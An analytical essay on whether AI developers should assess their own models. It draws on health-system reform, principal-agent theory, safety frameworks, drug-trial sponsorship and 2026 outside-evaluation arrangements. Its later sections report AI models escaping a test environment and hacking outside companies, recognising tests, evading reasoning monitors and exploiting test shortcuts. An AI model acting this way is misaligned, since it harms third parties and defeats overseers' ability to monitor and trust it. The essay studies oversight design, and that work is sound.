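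President Andrés Manuel López Obrador's government abolished Seguro Popular at the start of 2020. A new federal institute, INSABI, was to provide free care without enrollment, but it lasted only until 2023. Its successor, IMSS-Bienestar, is a public body tied to the largest social security institute, and it runs hospitals and clinics itself. Mexico thus moved from insurance that could buy care from others back toward a public body that delivers it.

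It is hard to say how either change affected patients, because Seguro Popular brought new entitlements as well as a new division of labor, and it was abolished just before the COVID-19 pandemic. The old segments survived both reforms. *Fragmentation in health system financing* (Hone, Mrejen and colleagues, 2026) still lists IMSS-Bienestar and the social security institutes as separate schemes for separate groups. It also notes that public spending per person has stayed lower for people without social security, although their health needs are greater.

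### The cost of dividing a system

Hone and colleagues reviewed what happens when a country divides health financing among many bodies that do not coordinate. They list six things that can be fragmented: purchasers, pools of money, rules on who qualifies, benefit packages, providers and methods of payment. High fragmentation generally goes with duplicated services, higher administrative costs and unequal access. They cite an earlier review of 49 studies, which found that systems with fewer payers tended to be fairer and to buy care more efficiently. Systems with many payers cost more to run, but gave people more choice and were less exposed to government interference.

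The evidence for cause and effect is weak. Most of the studies are observational and come from rich countries, and Hone and colleagues did not formally grade their quality. For example, access and financial protection improved after Turkey merged its public insurance schemes, but Turkey expanded coverage at the same time.

Most of these problems come from having several bodies do the same job side by side, which is the segmentation that structured pluralism was meant to fix. A country can have one payer, one regulator and independent hospitals, and still score low for fragmentation on most of the six counts. Hone and colleagues give the United Kingdom as an example of low fragmentation of purchasers, despite England's long-standing split between purchaser and provider. Iran had duplication among both payers and policymakers, with many insurers and two ministries steering them.

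Separating functions can still make a health system harder to govern. In *Assessing the feasibility and appropriateness of introducing a national health insurance scheme*, Gheorghe, Straehler-Pohl and colleagues (2019) examined the options for Malawi, whose health ministry funded, bought and provided a large share of care. They judged a separate purchasing agency the best option and expected it to make spending more efficient, based largely on experience in countries such as Turkey and Thailand. They also expected it to make governance substantially more complex and to require the ministry to become an active steward.

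Malawi had already separated funding from care in a limited way. The government paid facilities outside the health ministry, run by the Christian Health Association of Malawi, to treat patients under service agreements. Payments were late because the facilities sent incomplete invoices and officials checked them repeatedly, first in the district and then at two ministries in the capital.

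## The argument for separation, premise by premise

The health reforms changed several things at once, so they cannot settle whether separation itself helps. The reasoning in its favor is more general than health care and has six premises:

1. Each function has its own aim.
2. The aims of different functions sometimes clash.
3. An actor that holds two functions with clashing aims tends to favor the one that is better rewarded or more visible.
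4. Outsiders cannot easily see this happen.
5. A separate holder of the neglected function would not have the clashing aim.
6. The gain from separation exceeds the cost of dividing the work.

If all six premises are true of two functions, different actors should perform those functions. Anyone who uses the argument has to make it separately for each pair. It might work for developing and assessing AI models but fail for assessing them and writing the rules.

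### Different aims and when they clash

The aim of a function here means the result by which other people judge whoever performs it. Builders succeed when their system works and people use it. Financiers succeed when their money earns a return or buys what they wanted. Assessors succeed when their findings are accurate, and stewards succeed when the rules are fair and everyone follows them.

An organization's aims may not divide neatly. A company may want its models to be safe as sincerely as it wants to sell them, and a health ministry wants healthy patients whether it is writing rules or running wards. But a broad aim gives little guidance about what to do first. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) points out that governments do not ask any ministry to maximize social welfare. They expect the labor ministry to defend wage earners and the industry ministry to promote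 industry. Welfare is hard to measure and people disagree about how to weigh its parts, so in practice officials work toward narrower goals.

The premise that the aims clash is less obvious. A company has commercial reasons to want accurate tests, because faulty products drive customers away. Its interests diverge from everyone else's when an accident could cost more than the company could pay. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. The measure is worth having because it prevents $20 million of expected damage. But if the company has only $200 million to lose, the measure reduces its own expected losses by just $4 million, so skipping it is more profitable. The company also has little reason to pay for a test that might show it needs the measure. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet,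 2010) builds its theory of hazardous industries on this gap between the total damage and the company's own loss.

The premise is therefore much stronger for catastrophic risks than for everyday quality. If a model writes bad code, the paying customers suffer the consequences themselves and find out quickly.

### Why the better-rewarded task wins

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows how rewarding one task can damage another. In its model, a worker divides her effort between tasks, and her employer cannot see that effort and can pay only for measurable results. If her hours are interchangeable between tasks, she spends them wherever an extra hour earns the most. An extra hour on a task that nobody can measure earns nothing, so she will keep doing that task only if an extra hour on the measured task also earns nothing. An employer who needs both tasks done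 should therefore pay a flat wage, even if the employer can measure one of them perfectly.

Their example is paying teachers according to test scores, which gives teachers a reason to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and anything else the test doesn't measure. In 1989 a South Carolina teacher went further and gave her students answers to the statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

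The effect depends on whether the tasks compete for effort. In the simplest two-task version, the employer should pay a bonus for the measured task only if

B₁ > B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₂ is how much the cost of extra work on one task rises with work on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of extra work on the unmeasured task rises as more of it is done. C₁₂ is positive when the tasks compete, in which case the bonus does harm as well as good, and negative when work on one makes the other easier, in which case the bonus helps both.

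With two workers, the employer has a better option than weakening every bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that one worker should take the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong bonuses, and the other should take the hardest to measure, with weaker ones. In an AI company, launch dates and revenue are much easier to measure than the thoroughness of a search for hidden dangers.

Visibility can have the same effect as pay. Officials rarely earn large bonuses, but they care about promotion and their next job. Tirole imagines an official with two tasks, both of which an incompetent official would fail. One clear success is enough to prove ability, so the official puts all their effort into one task and neglects the other.

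The theory also suggests that a company could keep both tasks if it paid its staff flat salaries. This would help, particularly since Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people willingly do a certain amount of work without any bonus. But customers and investors would still reward the company for shipping a good model early, and they can hardly reward it for how hard its testers looked for dangers. Managers feel that pressure even if their own salaries are flat.

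### What outsiders can see

Tirole traces regulatory capture to officials having better information than voters and legislators, which lets them hide favoritism by withholding whatever would hurt the group they favor. A company that reports finding no dangerous abilities in its model has a similar advantage, because readers cannot easily tell whether the model is safe or the company did not search thoroughly.

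Outsiders may learn to detect such distortion over time. In *A Theory of Advocates*, a planner takes advice from a biased expert on a series of decisions. After each decision, she learns something about how accurate the advice was, and the expert has less reason to distort the next piece. This works well for claims the public can check. If a company exaggerates how well its model writes software, the many programmers who use it will soon notice.

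Checking risk estimates against outcomes works badly for rare disasters. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts about estimating the risks of advanced AI, notes that insurers can compare a model of flood risk with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. A company could therefore be too optimistic for years, and the first outcome to reveal the error might be the catastrophe itself.

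### What a separate holder would lack

The premise requires only that a separate holder lack the conflicting aim, not that the holder be neutral. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) is the standard source for the idea that opposed causes should have separate advocates, as in a criminal trial. Tirole had set out a simple version in 1993.

His model fits a decision about whether to release an AI system widely, to a few customers, or not at all. Limited release is the default. One investigator can look for evidence in favor of release, evidence against it, or both. Each search takes effort and succeeds 60 percent of the time. If she finds only evidence in favor, the system is released widely. If she finds only evidence against, it is not released. If she finds both or neither, the default stands. Her employer cannot judge the quality of her work and rewards her only if the decision departs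 from the default.

A single investigator has a 60 percent chance of the reward if she searches on one side. If she searches on both, she earns it only when one search succeeds and the other fails, which happens 48 percent of the time. She therefore never does both. In Tirole's model, this is true whenever a search is more likely than not to succeed. Two investigators with one cause each will both search if the reward for winning is high enough, in this case a little over four times the cost of a search.

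An employer who could pay for each piece of evidence would not need two investigators. Advocates also hide evidence. An energy ministry that discovers nuclear power will be expensive has no reason to say so, and Tirole warns that the default may then stand because one side concealed its evidence and the other found none. So the theory supports assigning someone to look for danger, but that person's reports will need checking too.

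A different line of theory assumes that regulators are self-interested. Laffont and Martimort's *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999) showed that splitting regulatory tasks, and the means of monitoring, among several such regulators can protect against capture. Hiriart and colleagues explain that separating regulators leaves the parties to a secret deal without some of the information they need to bargain well. A company can buy off one official who knows everything more efficiently than several who each know a part.

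Hiriart and colleagues add a version in which one monitor inspects a company before any accident and another investigates afterwards. A company that has neglected safety wants to bribe the inspector. If the inspector would also investigate any accident, the company can spread the bribe over every possible outcome in small amounts that are easy to hide. If someone else investigates, a successful investigation would expose the bribe, so the company has to pay more in fewer outcomes, and large bribes are disproportionately hard to conceal. Canada made a similar split when it moved aviation accident investigations from its transport department to an independent board.

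Conflicts of interest can remain after formal separation. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that a company may reward a friendly regulator with a job. Unlike a bribe, the hiring is public, so future regulators also learn that being accommodating is rewarded. Separate regulators who all hope to work for the same few companies would have similar reasons to go easy on them.

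The premise holds in a modest form. An outside assessor does not lose revenue when a launch is delayed, which removes one strong reason to find a model safe. Assessors may still hope for a job or a repeat contract, and these incentives need separate remedies, such as a waiting period before an official may join the industry.

### Whether the gain is worth the cost

The people who built a model know the most about it, including what went into its training and which strange behaviors appeared along the way. An outsider may need months to learn what they could explain in an afternoon. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, building and assessing can make each other easier, which favors keeping the two tasks together.

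Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe proposed that the developer draft the basic account of how its system might cause harm, and that outside evaluators validate, challenge or extend it using independent information. Participants also favored tiered disclosure, with the most sensitive details going only to trusted technical bodies. These proposals answer much of the objection, but outsiders will find it hard to challenge something that the developer left out of its draft. Another concern raised at the workshop was that a small, specialized oversight body may struggle to get the access it needs.

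Separation also makes coordination harder, as it did for Iran's health and welfare ministries. Caro Burnett and Carrasco (2011), in *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm*, found that two regulators who do not fully coordinate monitor a company more, but set it easier cost targets, than two who do. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, found that having two regulators made the outcome less efficient but also reduced the company's profit from knowing more than they did. Both papers concern regulators who share power over a company's conduct. An assessor that only tests and reports, like Britain's AI Security Institute, has less opportunity to conflict with the regulator.

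Dividing the work can also blur accountability. If an AI model helps someone carry out a serious attack, the developer may truthfully say that it passed the official test, the testers that they measured only what they were asked to measure, and the regulator that nobody reported a problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives this worry some support, because in that model it is never optimal for two workers to share responsibility for the same task. Each would bear some of the risk that bad luck affects the results, and the employer would have to compensate both for it.

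But that result is evidence against sharing a task, and is compatible with giving each body a whole one. A law can make the assessor responsible for the accuracy of the finding and the regulator for what follows from it, while the developer remains liable for the harm. However, real tasks cannot always be divided this clearly. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that output and quality sometimes cannot be separated, and a developer makes many safety decisions during training, long before there is a finished model to hand over.

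Nobody knows in general whether the gains from separation exceed these costs. In the model of Hiriart and colleagues, the gain is zero if either monitor never inspects, and a government has to weigh any gain against the fixed cost of a new agency. They expect separation to be worthwhile where inspections are cheap and routine, and where companies need strong incentives because safety takes substantial effort. Frontier AI fits the second description much better than the first. Hiriart and colleagues also expect separation to lead to more inspections overall, and so to require larger budgets. Their main result assumes that the two monitors do not collude with each other.

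In general, the case for separating these roles is strongest when the possible harm is large, outsiders bear most of it, and mistakes take a long time to show. It is weak when customers can judge the product themselves and the builder has most of the relevant knowledge.

### Degrees of separation

Separation comes in degrees, and some of the costs can be avoided by choosing a milder one. An assessor can differ from a builder in four ways:

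| What is separate | What this changes | What can still influence the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | Daily work and targets | A shared boss, budget and share price |
| Legal bodies | Ownership, contracts and liability | Dependence on one customer or donor |
| Money | The source of the assessor's income | Whoever can choose or dismiss the assessor |
| Power of appointment | Who picks the assessor and its leaders, and who can remove them | Hopes of a later job, and the need for access to the model |

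These do not have to come in order. For example, a testing agency might have a director whom no company can dismiss but still be funded by company fees.

### Three invented cases

Suppose an AI company gives its 40-person safety team a veto over releases, separate targets and no launch bonuses. This achieves more than critics of self-assessment might expect, because Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory is about dividing jobs, which can be done within a single firm. The team also has the best possible access to the model.

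Two weeks before a launch, the team finds an ambiguous sign that the model could help a novice make a pathogen, and asks for another month. The chief executive cannot overrule the team's veto but can replace the head of the team, and everyone on the team knows it. Tirole notes a similar weakness in governments, where setting a strict finance ministry against a generous spending ministry achieves little if the prime minister routinely takes over both jobs. The veto would be more effective if only independent board members could dismiss the head of the team. Even then, the team's salaries would depend on the company's survival, and its members might own shares.

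Next, suppose the company sends the model to a university laboratory and pays 60 percent of the laboratory's budget under an annual contract. The laboratory is a separate legal body and the university appoints its staff, so no company executive can fire the director. But the company chose the laboratory and can decline to renew the contract.

Funding can influence an assessor even if nobody makes a threat. *How the insiders win* (Bownds, 2021) quotes a study by Bertrand and colleagues of comments on proposed US federal rules. When a company comments on a rule, nonprofits that recently received grants from its foundation submit comments closer to the company's own than other nonprofits do. Commenting on a rule differs from running a laboratory test, and companies may give to groups that already agree with them. But a company that chooses its own tester can also look for one that already agrees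 with it. A testing laboratory would be more independent if another body chose and paid it, even if the company ultimately supplied the money.

Finally, suppose a regulator trains its own AI models and uses them to attack companies' models to find weaknesses. It is separate from the companies in all four ways, yet it combines stewardship, production and assessment. The conflict of interest is small if the regulator uses its models only for testing, because it then has no sales to protect. Building them also gives it expertise that it would otherwise have to borrow from the industry. However, its engineers may come to find building models more exciting than inspecting them, and another body should check that the regulator's own models are safe.

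The regulator's position changes if it starts supplying its models to hospitals and tax offices. It then has users, a reputation as a builder and perhaps a budget that depends on both. If it finds a flaw that its own model shares with a company's, a strict ruling would take its own product out of service too, putting it in the same position as the health ministry with the unsafe ward.

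## Developers that assess their own systems

The leading AI developers assess their own models before release, under rules they also write. Each company publishes its rules in a document usually called a safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework lists dangerous abilities and the precautions the company promises to take before going further with a model that has them.

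### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI (2026) still described it that May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The company first chooses which dangerous abilities to measure and sets thresholds for them. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and self-improvement, which means the ability to speed up AI research. It sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model counts as High if it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, for instance by giving people with basic technical training real help in making a known biological threat. It counts as Critical if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and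 Critical models also need them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, approves the account of how each harm could occur.

Next, staff run automated tests on every model the framework covers. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. The advisory group can ask for further testing, such as a laboratory study. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and try to draw out its full ability, because a determined attacker would do the same.

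How hard testers try can change the result a great deal. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested models on simulated cyberattacks. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the upper limit. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have understated the models' abilities without being dishonest.

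Someone then has to interpret the results. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a human about 13 hours. Reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and not counting those successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours. At OpenAI, the advisory group makes such judgments. It considers both the scores and the quality of the tests, and no score automatically determines the outcome.

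If the model has crossed a threshold, staff report on the planned safeguards, and the advisory group recommends whether to release it. OpenAI's executives make the final decision, overseen by a board committee. They may lower a requirement if a rival has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In that case OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

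Finally, the company publishes a system card with the results and its reasons for releasing the model. It may leave out details for safety reasons or to protect intellectual property.

| Step | Who decides | Who could contradict the company | What limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the thresholds | The company | Critics and legislators | California and New York require companies to publish a framework and follow it, but leave the content largely to them |
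| Running the tests | The company | Government institutes and private testers | In Britain and the US they depend on the company for early access |
| Interpreting the results | The company's advisory group | Outside experts | The group chooses whether to consult them |
| Deciding on release | Executives | The board's committee; in Europe, the AI Office | The committee belongs to the company's own governance; the AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August 2026 |
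| Publishing the system card | The company | Anyone who tests the released model | They cannot see internal records or unreleased versions |

### Safety cases and release reviews in late 2026

The 2025 framework concentrated on release, but a model can do damage earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI models, one of them still in testing, escaped a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a process that starts sooner. A model needs a safety review to move from research in sealed-off environments to use by OpenAI's own staff, and another before release to the public.

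OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which AI agents act must now have an approved safety case. A central system checks each job's authorization and can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

These reviews have led to costly delays. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. One reason was preliminary evidence from its own tests that its coming Astra model might rate as Critical in cybersecurity. In late September the company held back an update, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping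 Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorized.

OpenAI has also reported unwelcome results. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of system cards, quotes the company's latest card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and disclosed that it showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra had. In some tests, it was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

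But OpenAI released that model in November. Under the 2025 framework, the company had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet, but they could be stronger than its earlier ones and still be inadequate for a Critical model. For such decisions, it names its own advisory group and the board's committee as reviewers. It writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" by the advisory group, so it is unclear which ones must be.

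### Evidence that self-assessment bends

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* summarizes the group's findings and includes the companies' responses.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated High in cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet this standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that can also act alone over long periods. Mowshowitz and another critic, Steven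 Adler, concluded that the wording was clear.

The framework partly supports OpenAI's reading, because its description of the cybersecurity risk mentions long-range autonomy. But the requirement itself, in the next column of the same table, does not make long-range autonomy a condition. On OpenAI's reading, whether a model needed the safeguards depended on an ability that the company said it had no robust way to measure. No independent body had the authority to settle the dispute before OpenAI released the model.

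Google's case concerned what counts as a new model. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week afterwards Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is plausible but unproven.

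xAI had set an unusually precise limit: it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. The company answered that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

In February 2026 Anthropic openly dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said Anthropic could not make such commitments alone while competitors raced ahead.

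Karnofsky's account is probably the best evidence here, because he had little to gain by admitting the pressure. The Midas Project's record shows how much room companies have to interpret their own rules, but not how often they bend them, because the project looks for failures and doesn't count the promises that companies kept.

The incidents of summer 2026 raise the separate problem of what companies notice and report. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months before, which nobody had detected at the time. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. This fits the Anthropic case well but is somewhat too strong for the Hugging Face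 case, since Hugging Face's security team had also noticed suspicious activity. Freedman and Hadfield support a bill that would license outside verifiers, so they have a stake in the argument.

### What drug studies suggest

Medicine has much better data than AI does on what happens when a company studies its own product. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence network Cochrane, combined the results of 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with other studies. The sponsored studies reported favorable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often as the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and reached favorable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions also matched their own results less often.

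The industry studies were no worse by the usual standards of method, and they were more likely to be properly blinded, so that patients and doctors did not know who was getting which treatment. The difference must come from something that standard quality checks miss. A sponsor can compare its drug with a weak rival or with too low a dose of a rival, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished, and each published trial will still look sound. AI testers have similar choices about which abilities to look for and when to stop testing.

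*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Tamar Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different sponsors and found that a drug looked more effective when its maker paid for the trial. Because the drugs were the same, the gap can't be explained simply by manufacturers sponsoring trials of better drugs. It shrank as rules requiring companies to register trials in advance took hold, which suggests that selective publication was part of the cause.

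We can infer little about AI from the size of the effect in drug trials. Those trials follow more settled methods than tests of AI models, and a regulator can refuse to approve a drug whatever the company concludes. These differences suggest that AI companies have more freedom to favor their own products, but drug makers have decades more experience of doing so.

### Outside testing on the developer's terms

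Developers let outsiders test their models, but they control what the testers see, how long testing lasts and what the testers may publish. METR said in 2025 that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models before release, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more effort would have drawn higher performance from the models. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

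Access has improved in some ways. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has given METR and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, access to its models' written reasoning. This matters because a model that answers correctly may reveal in its reasoning that it suspects a test. When Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose, it answered almost every question correctly. But in 52 percent of those samples, its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test.

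A rival developer can also do the testing. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's findings from an exercise in which each company ran its in-house tests on the other's models. The exercise covered only models that were already publicly available, so it could not inform the decision to release them.

Developers have controlled publication most tightly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) printed excerpts from the company's contracts with testers. The contracts required testers to submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. The contract terms and everything testers learned from using unreleased models were confidential, so testers could not freely explain the conditions they had worked under. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy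 and has approved reports by several critical groups, but the clauses it printed do not limit its veto to those grounds.

METR accepted a milder version of this arrangement for its first Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and review private evidence about whether AI agents might cause harm inside the companies. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve the non-public evidence that would appear in the public report.

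### Embedded evaluators and the October dismissals

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same, with "employee-like access". OpenAI's more detailed plan, which Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* summarizes, included reviews of safety cases and investigations of serious incidents. But it made access proportionate to each agreed assessment, which is narrower than employee-like access.

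Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three say the company used pretexts to punish them for speaking out or working with outsiders. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, without details, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to safety organizations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which she had once needed for work and could not get IT to remove.

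The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak, who believed the real reason he was fired was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

OpenAI disputes all of this. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information. They said the breach went beyond what the three had described and had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The company told reporters each had broken the rules more than once. It also said it agreed with the recommendations in their open letter, including continued work with outside assessors.

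Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. But even if OpenAI is right, the episode exposes a weakness in embedded evaluation. The assessors need employees to explain what the records mean, and those employees depend on the company for their jobs. Many will tell assessors less if they cannot tell which candid answers would breach confidentiality.

On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR examines misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which the model learns from rewards. Transluce checks the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire analyzes the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so it acts more as a contractor than as an inspector.

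Apollo's role is the most fully described. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the company's control over them and whether anyone could tell from the models' reasoning. Apollo receives training data, records of flagged behavior and unreleased models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavorable.

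Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks conversations with staff are valuable because "they tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

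In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the program but noted that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An assessor with that task could have ruled on the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. By early December, some participants also had doubts. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Transluce also said that it had less access than an employee.

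### Who controls the findings

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without the company's editorial control. OpenAI has also endorsed editorial independence, so the dispute is mostly about what that means in a contract.

Apollo's terms go well beyond the clauses that OpenAI published in 2025. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot demand them just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions and describe the limits on its work. A stricter rule applies to what Apollo learns in conversations with OpenAI employees, which it can publish only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can say so.

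This protects the company from rumor and would let an attentive reader see that something is missing. But a reader who learns that OpenAI declined to confirm an unspecified statement cannot tell whether the statement was a trivial error or a serious warning. An opinion column in the Financial Express proposes a reasonable alternative in which the company may correct facts and point out security risks, while an independent reviewer decides what to withhold. The evaluator would keep control of its technical conclusions, and the public version would record any material disagreement.

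### How far an assessor must trust the company

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, the assessor relies less on the company's unverified claims and examines more of the organization.

Suppose a company claims that none of its models tried to escape its control during internal use. At the first level, an assessor might check the records the company supplies and assume they are complete. At the second, the assessor would see more private information, interview staff and examine how the company handles alarms, and so rely less on the company's word. The third level falls between the second and the fourth, at which the assessor could rule out that the company had hidden or altered anything important.

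Brundage and colleagues consider the first level the best practice in use at the start of 2026 and recommend it for frontier AI generally. They want the companies closest to the state of the art to reach the second level soon. The top two levels are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. Audit findings at any level should also expire when their assumptions no longer hold, because a company may change a model within days of the audit.

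Apollo's pilot is hard to place on this scale. Its access to training data and unreleased models resembles the second level, but that level also requires a broad assessment of the company's risks, and Apollo may examine only agreed claims about particular models. An assessor with deep access to a small area might still have to trust the company about everything outside it.

### The developers' case

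Developers have good reasons for doing much of the assessment themselves. They know their models best, and they can monitor them continuously, which outsiders with a few weeks of access cannot do. Continuous monitoring matters because the most dangerous moment may come before a finished model reaches an outside laboratory. OpenAI's monitoring system inspects model activity at every token during the training and testing of its most capable models that use tools. It is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and it adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored activity needs.

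Some tests also require equipment that few outsiders have. Before releasing the open model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user might achieve. It then asked outside experts to review the methods and results of this expensive experiment rather than repeat it, and changed its procedure in response to their criticisms.

This experience supports having developers run many of the tests, but it is a weaker reason to make them the only judges of whether they have kept their promises. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about the meaning of a requirement in a public document, which an outsider can interpret without large amounts of computing power.

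Secrecy is harder to reconcile with outside assessment. A full account of how a model helps with a biological weapon could itself help someone build one, and details of training methods are valuable to competitors. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a few members of an audit team see the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a summary, while the board and in some cases a regulator would receive the full report. Giving more outsiders access still increases the risk of leaks, and the company has to screen people it did not hire.

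## Who chooses and pays the assessor

An outside assessor with full access may still go easy on a company that pays for the work. When a company hires its own assessor, an arrangement called auditee-pays, it can look for a lenient one and negotiate a fee too low for thorough testing. It also decides whether the assessor gets more work the next year.

The powers to choose the assessor, set the fee and decide whether the assessor keeps the job matter more than the source of the money. A learner driver pays for the driving test but has none of these powers over the examiner, and few people think the fee corrupts the result.

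### When an honest report pays

Imagine a laboratory that cares only about money and has found a serious fault in a client's AI model. It will report the fault only if

chance of exposure × penalty for a false pass > future fees lost by failing the client.

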